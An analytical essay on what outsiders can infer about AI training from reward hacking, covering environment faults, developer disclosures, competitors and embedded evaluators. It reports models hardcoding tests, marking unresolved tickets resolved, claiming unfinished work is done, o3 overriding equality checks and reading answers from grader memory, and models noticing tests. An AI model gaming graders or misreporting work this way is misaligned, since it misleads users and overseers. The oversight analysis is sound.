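Auriel W's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, published in June 2026, describes faults found over five years of reading thousands of training attempts. Auriel W has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, but the article is mainly a warning to people who build and sell environments, not a report on Gemini. Its examples illustrate types of fault rather than particular incidents.

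One example is a coding agent that learns to hardcode outputs because its grader checks only whether the tests pass. This explanation was common knowledge by mid-2026, so the example is useful mainly as evidence that another experienced practitioner considers the problem common.

Auriel W also describes a customer-support environment that rewards an agent for changing a ticket's status from open to resolved. The agent learns to click "resolve" even when the customer still has the problem. This closely resembles the cause that Ryan Greenblatt proposed two months earlier for agents that report unfinished work as finished. The example shows that an experienced builder considers such graders a real problem, but it doesn't show that Anthropic used them.

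Environment faults unrelated to cheating may matter more to outsiders trying to infer how a model was trained. In one example, a simulated sales database returns outdated records when it is busy. The agent makes a sensible decision based on those records and is punished for it. It learns to avoid the correct procedure and send marketing emails instead. Someone who saw the finished model avoid the database might call it lazy, or suspect that training penalized long attempts, when the cause was a bug that punished good work.

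Another fault arises when a training environment offers an action that the finished product lacks. The model learns to rely on that action and may keep trying to use it after release. It would then be attempting an out-of-place shortcut even if no grader in training was exploitable. Perhaps o3 had trained on contest problems that came with sample answers it was allowed to read, and went looking for them in METR's task. In that case, the search would result from training even though training had not rewarded cheating.

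Some environments also hide failures. When a request times out, the software returns a default value instead of an error, and the model learns that certain actions always succeed. This could train an agent to run a script and report success without checking whether it worked. It is a less convincing explanation for Greenblatt's agents, which often admitted the failure as soon as he asked.

A model can also pick up bad habits because an environment looks artificial. In *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly*, Auriel attributes low-effort attempts and unexpected shortcuts to this. If that is right, two environments with equally sound graders could produce different amounts of cheating because one looks more like a test. OpenAI's finding that o3 increasingly reasoned about being tested makes this plausible, but comparing realistic and artificial versions of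 the same task during training would give better evidence.

Auriel W advises developers to fix the environment before blaming the model if faults in the environment cause more than 5% of attempts to fail. A run of 5.3 million attempts, the size of DeepSeek's, could meet this standard and still contain about 265,000 such failures. Outsiders should therefore expect some traces of broken software in any heavily trained model, even one from a careful developer.

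### Comparing the inferences with the disclosures

In the table below, an inference is "confirmed" if the developer has stated that cause for that model. It is "partly confirmed" if a statement from an insider supports a weaker or more general version of it, or concerns a similar model. It is "untested" if no developer has said whether it is true, however plausible it is.

Greenblatt's guesses about Anthropic's training are all untested in this sense. His guess that Anthropic penalised edits to test files is the closest to something Anthropic has disclosed. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had made its reward signal more robust to hacking, but it did not mention such a penalty, and it was describing models older than the ones he used.

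| Inference | Source and date | Inside evidence and date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing earned reward in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training | Users, from February 2025 | Anthropic, February 2025 | Confirmed, but most users' inferences came later |
| Anthropic had not noticed the special-casing before release | A natural assumption for users | Anthropic, February 2025 | Contradicted |
| Some of o3's training graders rewarded cheating | Rumour, February 2025; METR, June 2025 | OpenAI, March 2025, on a similar model | Partly confirmed |
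| Overriding equality earned reward in o3's training | Rumour, February 2025 | None; METR saw the exploit only in the released model | Untested |
| o3 searched for answers because finding them had earned reward | METR, June 2025 | OpenAI, March 2026, on searches for a grader | Partly confirmed: similar searching grew in training, but the reward for it is unknown |
| o3's growing attention to grading reflects frequent successful cheating at that stage | A natural reading of the growth | OpenAI, March 2026 | Contradicted for the cheating that OpenAI could detect |
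| Graders that accept guesses or unchecked claims taught o3 to invent results | Transluce, April 2025, on guessing; forum users, on unchecked claims | OpenAI, August 2025, on models in general | Partly confirmed |
| Models train mostly on tasks they usually fail | 1a3orn, July 2026 | Barber and Denain, January 2026 | Partly confirmed, but the inference drew on the interviews |
| Graders that missed omissions taught Claude models to skip work | Redwood Research, April 2026 | None for Claude; Auriel W describes similar graders, June 2026 | Untested |
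| Length penalties or cut-off attempts taught Claude models to stop early | Redwood Research, April 2026 | None | Untested |
| Business training made Claude models ruthless in simulations | Andon Labs, June 2026 | Anthropic, May 2026, on Opus 4.7 | Partly confirmed, but the disclosure came first |

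## What competitors could learn from the behaviour

A public report that o3 swaps out scoring functions is useful to OpenAI's rivals only if it changes what they do. Suppose a rival already thinks it 95% likely that some of OpenAI's graders were exploitable, and the report raises this to 98%. The rival still has to build its own environments and check its own graders. The 95% is invented, but the true figure was probably high, since the people Barber and Denain interviewed across the industry worried about reward hacking more than any other flaw.

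Keeping such reports private would do little to hide the behaviour, because anyone with access to a released model can give it a task with a weak grader and watch what it does. METR measured o3's cheating rates on a pre-release version, but took all its published examples from the released one. A one-week course project reproduced the cheating on METR's fine-tuning task. A report mainly saves a rival the work of finding the cases and reading the transcripts. It gives rivals more than that when it covers things outsiders can't see without the company's help, such as o3's full chain of thought or models used only internally.

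### What cheating leaves out

| What a rival might want to know | What cheating in a released model reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any grader was exploitable | Often good evidence that one was | Which grader, and how many others |
| The mix of training tasks | An occasional hint | The proportions, and most of the tasks |
| The environments | Almost nothing | The files, tools, tasks and graders |
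| The training algorithm | Very little, since different formulas can produce the same behaviour | The formula and its settings |
| The fix | Whether a later model cheats less | What the developer changed |

Training environments take the most work to make, and a competitor can't rebuild one from a hack. When o3 submits an object that counts as equal to everything, a competitor can work out what kind of check it would get past, but still lacks the software projects, tests and correct answers needed to train a model.

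The exploits are more useful to a rival for checking its own graders than for inferring how the model was trained. A developer that reads how o3 found METR's answer in the grader's memory can check whether any of its own graders run in the same process as the submissions, and move those submissions to a separate process. This helps even if OpenAI's training graders never had that flaw.

A rival can also get more from a model's ordinary answers than from its cheating. A company that fine-tunes on another model's answers or reasoning, as the developers of OLMo 3 did, can pick up some of that model's skill without knowing anything about the graders used to train it. That gives developers a commercial reason to hide a model's reasoning, whether or not the model cheats.

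### Thirteen system cards

Developers' safety documents contain much more that a rival could use. Jiacai Liu read all 13 cards that Anthropic had published from Claude 2 to Mythos Preview and extracted everything about reward hacking. Liu posted the results on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and Jian Hu compiled an English version in April 2026. Liu and Hu (2026) organise the material around how Anthropic detects reward hacking, which types have appeared, and how the company measures and reduces them.

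Anthropic's system cards show that it regularly uses its best current model to monitor the next model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. This began with the automated classifier it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training. A rival could copy the method by having its strongest model read attempts during training, so that staff can repair a grader before an exploit spreads. The rival could hardly have learned this from Claude's behaviour, because monitoring leaves no recognisable mark on the code that the finished model writes.

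The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a 13-page chapter on reward hacking, covering mitigations, evaluations, prompting advice for Claude Code and an analysis of the models' behaviour. A rival could likewise test its models on impossible coding tasks, or check whether its instructions match what it rewards. It would still have to find the loopholes in its own environments, because Anthropic did not publish the ones it used.

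All the figures in the compilation come from Anthropic's documents. Liu and Hu make one inference from the product itself, that Claude Code must have gone through extensive reinforcement learning because it was the leading coding agent. They base this on the agent's competence rather than its cheating, and it is the most general of the four claims an observer might make about training.

Anthropic has also disclosed working fixes outside its system cards. *Natural Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports experiments in real coding environments from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training, where preventing the hacks, making the training more diverse, and inoculation prompting were all effective. Anyone who saw Claude hardcode a test could suggest preventing the hacks, but inoculation prompting is much harder to guess from a transcript because it involves telling the model during training that it may cheat.

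Nobody has shown that a rival trained a better model because of these disclosures. But a developer concerned about leaks should worry more about its own documents than about users posting examples of hardcoded tests.

### Buying environments

A rival may be able to buy some of the environments themselves, because vendors can sell the same environments and tasks to several laboratories. Barber and Denain collected typical prices: about $20,000 for a copy of a website, around $300,000 for a detailed replica of a complex product such as Slack, and usually $200 to $2,000 for a single task. Two founders independently estimated that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

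At $1,000 per task, a set of 1,000 tasks would cost $1 million, or $4 million to $5 million with exclusive rights. A vendor that expected to sell the set to four or five laboratories would have to charge about $3 million to $4 million extra just to make up for the lost sales, so the premium doesn't measure how much a rival would gain from the tasks.

A competitor that buys a training environment gets the files, tools and graders that a model's behaviour does not reveal, along with their flaws. If two developers train on the same faulty environment, their models could learn the same exploit. Each developer would then be better placed than other outsiders to recognise the environment from the other's model, but it would learn little more than that its rival had bought from the same supplier.

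A developer closes this channel when it signs exclusive deals or builds environments itself. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently been building substantially more environments themselves. Building in-house avoids paying the vendor's margin, uses the developer's own expertise in areas such as AI research, and keeps its training priorities confidential.

Rivals can still learn something about those priorities from public announcements. Companies advertise jobs for people who build environments, and some announce partnerships, such as Anthropic's with Benchling on biology and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Barber and Denain don't know the details, but they think such partners often help create environments or tasks. A partnership on shopping is probably a better clue to the mix of training tasks than any odd habit in the released model.

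### Letting outsiders check the evidence

Developers can also let outsiders examine evidence about training without publishing it. In an early pilot, OpenAI ran METR's classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3 and returned 25 reasoning traces. METR recommended this kind of monitoring because it gives outsiders some assurance while limiting leaks of intellectual property.

A sample of 25 traces can confirm that the flagged cases are real, but it is too small to show how many cases the classifier missed. Only 10 of the traces came from a random sample of the lower-scoring queries. If 10% of those queries had involved reasoning about reward hacking, there would still be about a 35% chance that none of the 10 traces showed it.

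METR had broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and considered what incentives the companies' training had created. It also relied on statements that the companies had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. An outsider could not have confirmed this by reading the reasoning, since a model's reasoning might be legible because it learned from human text or because it was rewarded for clarity.

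In exchange for this access, some evidence was left out of the public report. METR told readers about redactions in a summary statement, but acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a qualification there or a note elsewhere. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

#### Anthropic's redactions

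In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators to help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. The following month, the company began giving a METR team employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives training information as an example of commercially sensitive material that the company can't publish but can show to evaluators, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

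METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

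Anthropic treated reward hacking differently in May 2025, when it published cheating rates from two of its own training environments. It may have thought the rates would help rivals very little, or that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the drawbacks. Competition may also have made the company more guarded since then. Still, the contrast is some evidence that developers don't consider their models' cheating a valuable secret.

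Redaction makes readers rely more on the evaluator's judgement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR isn't independent enough for this role, because its staff have social ties to AI companies, it shares a building with some of those companies' employees, and Anthropic can revoke its authority. These objections matter less for claims that METR can support with public evidence, such as o3's transcripts.

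#### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Tests of a finished model can miss what happened during its development. The problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

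METR's part comes closest to the inferences that outsiders have been making. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, using samples of training attempts, saved versions of the model and monitoring records. If 0.5% of the attempts in that run had earned reward by cheating, a random sample of 1,000 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If METR recognised the cheating, it could report, without describing any training environment, that some graders had rewarded it. The finding would not establish why o3 searched for missing answer files, because o3 came from an earlier run.

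Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and one question in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether training encourages models to subvert human control. In earlier joint work, the two organisations found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour satisfying a grader over doing what the user had asked. Apollo could publish that conclusion about training without publishing OpenAI's environments.

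Under the new terms, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a team had knowingly left a leaky grader in place. Apollo could find the leak in the training records without OpenAI's confirmation, but it might need that confirmation to publish that the team knew. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal.

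Transluce's pilot with OpenAI runs for six weeks from early December 2026 and includes transcripts from past training runs. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

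OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticises the narrow scopes and the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Such messages could show when staff first noticed an exploit and how long they took to fix it, which would help outsiders judge how careful a developer was.

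### Forecasts based on poor environments

Claims about the quality of training environments also affect forecasts of AI progress. In 2025 some people argued that developers had scaled up computing power for reinforcement learning faster than they could find decent environments. They concluded that much of that computing power had gone into poor tasks, and that performance would jump once companies obtained good ones. Reports of cheating seem to support the premise, because an exploitable grader makes an environment poor.

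Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025). He agreed that better environments would matter a good deal, but thought that improvements in environments had already produced a substantial part of the progress since late 2024, so further improvement was needed just to keep progress on trend.

Suppose models improve by 10 points a year on some scale, and 4 of those points come from better training environments. If environments keep adding 4 points a year, the total stays at 10, however bad today's environments are. Environments would speed up progress only if they added more than 4 points a year without an equal slowdown elsewhere. Cheating by released models shows that environments have room to improve, but not how quickly they will. People who forecast a jump and people who forecast steady progress would both have expected to see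 this cheating in 2025, so it barely favours either forecast.

Greenblatt considered the objection that companies had only recently begun to take environment quality seriously. He expected the extra effort to displace other work that was nearly as useful, leaving the trend roughly intact. He conceded that progress would speed up if environments turned out to be a much better use of resources, but he saw little public evidence that they were.

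Another objection was that companies had been botching their training runs and would soon stop. He doubted fixing the mistakes would bring more than a fourfold gain in effective computing power, or about half a year of progress, because a company losing more than that could train at a quarter of the scale until it had solved its problems. He also thought AI systems' help in building training environments would grow gradually, with no sudden jump.

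Greenblatt estimated that a leading company could reasonably spend $1 billion on environments, enough for a million at $1,000 each. The figure was realistic, because Barber and Denain cite a news report from the same month that Anthropic had discussed spending more than that over the following year. They also cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per training task. At that rate, a $200 task with a broken grader can waste $2,400 of computing, 12 times the task's price. Developers therefore already had a strong reason to improve their graders, which favours Greenblatt's view that the improvement was under way. However, such a large increase in spending could also have produced the jump he doubted.

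Progress since then looks faster than the trend he extrapolated, which had models completing half of easily checked, month-long tasks by about September 2028. By mid-2026, METR was reporting that agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to verify. The two measures aren't the same, though. METR's finding also doesn't show that better environments were responsible, because developers had more computing power and more help from AI too. To isolate the effect of the environments, someone would have to train the same model on old and new ones with equal computing power, and only the developers have both sets.
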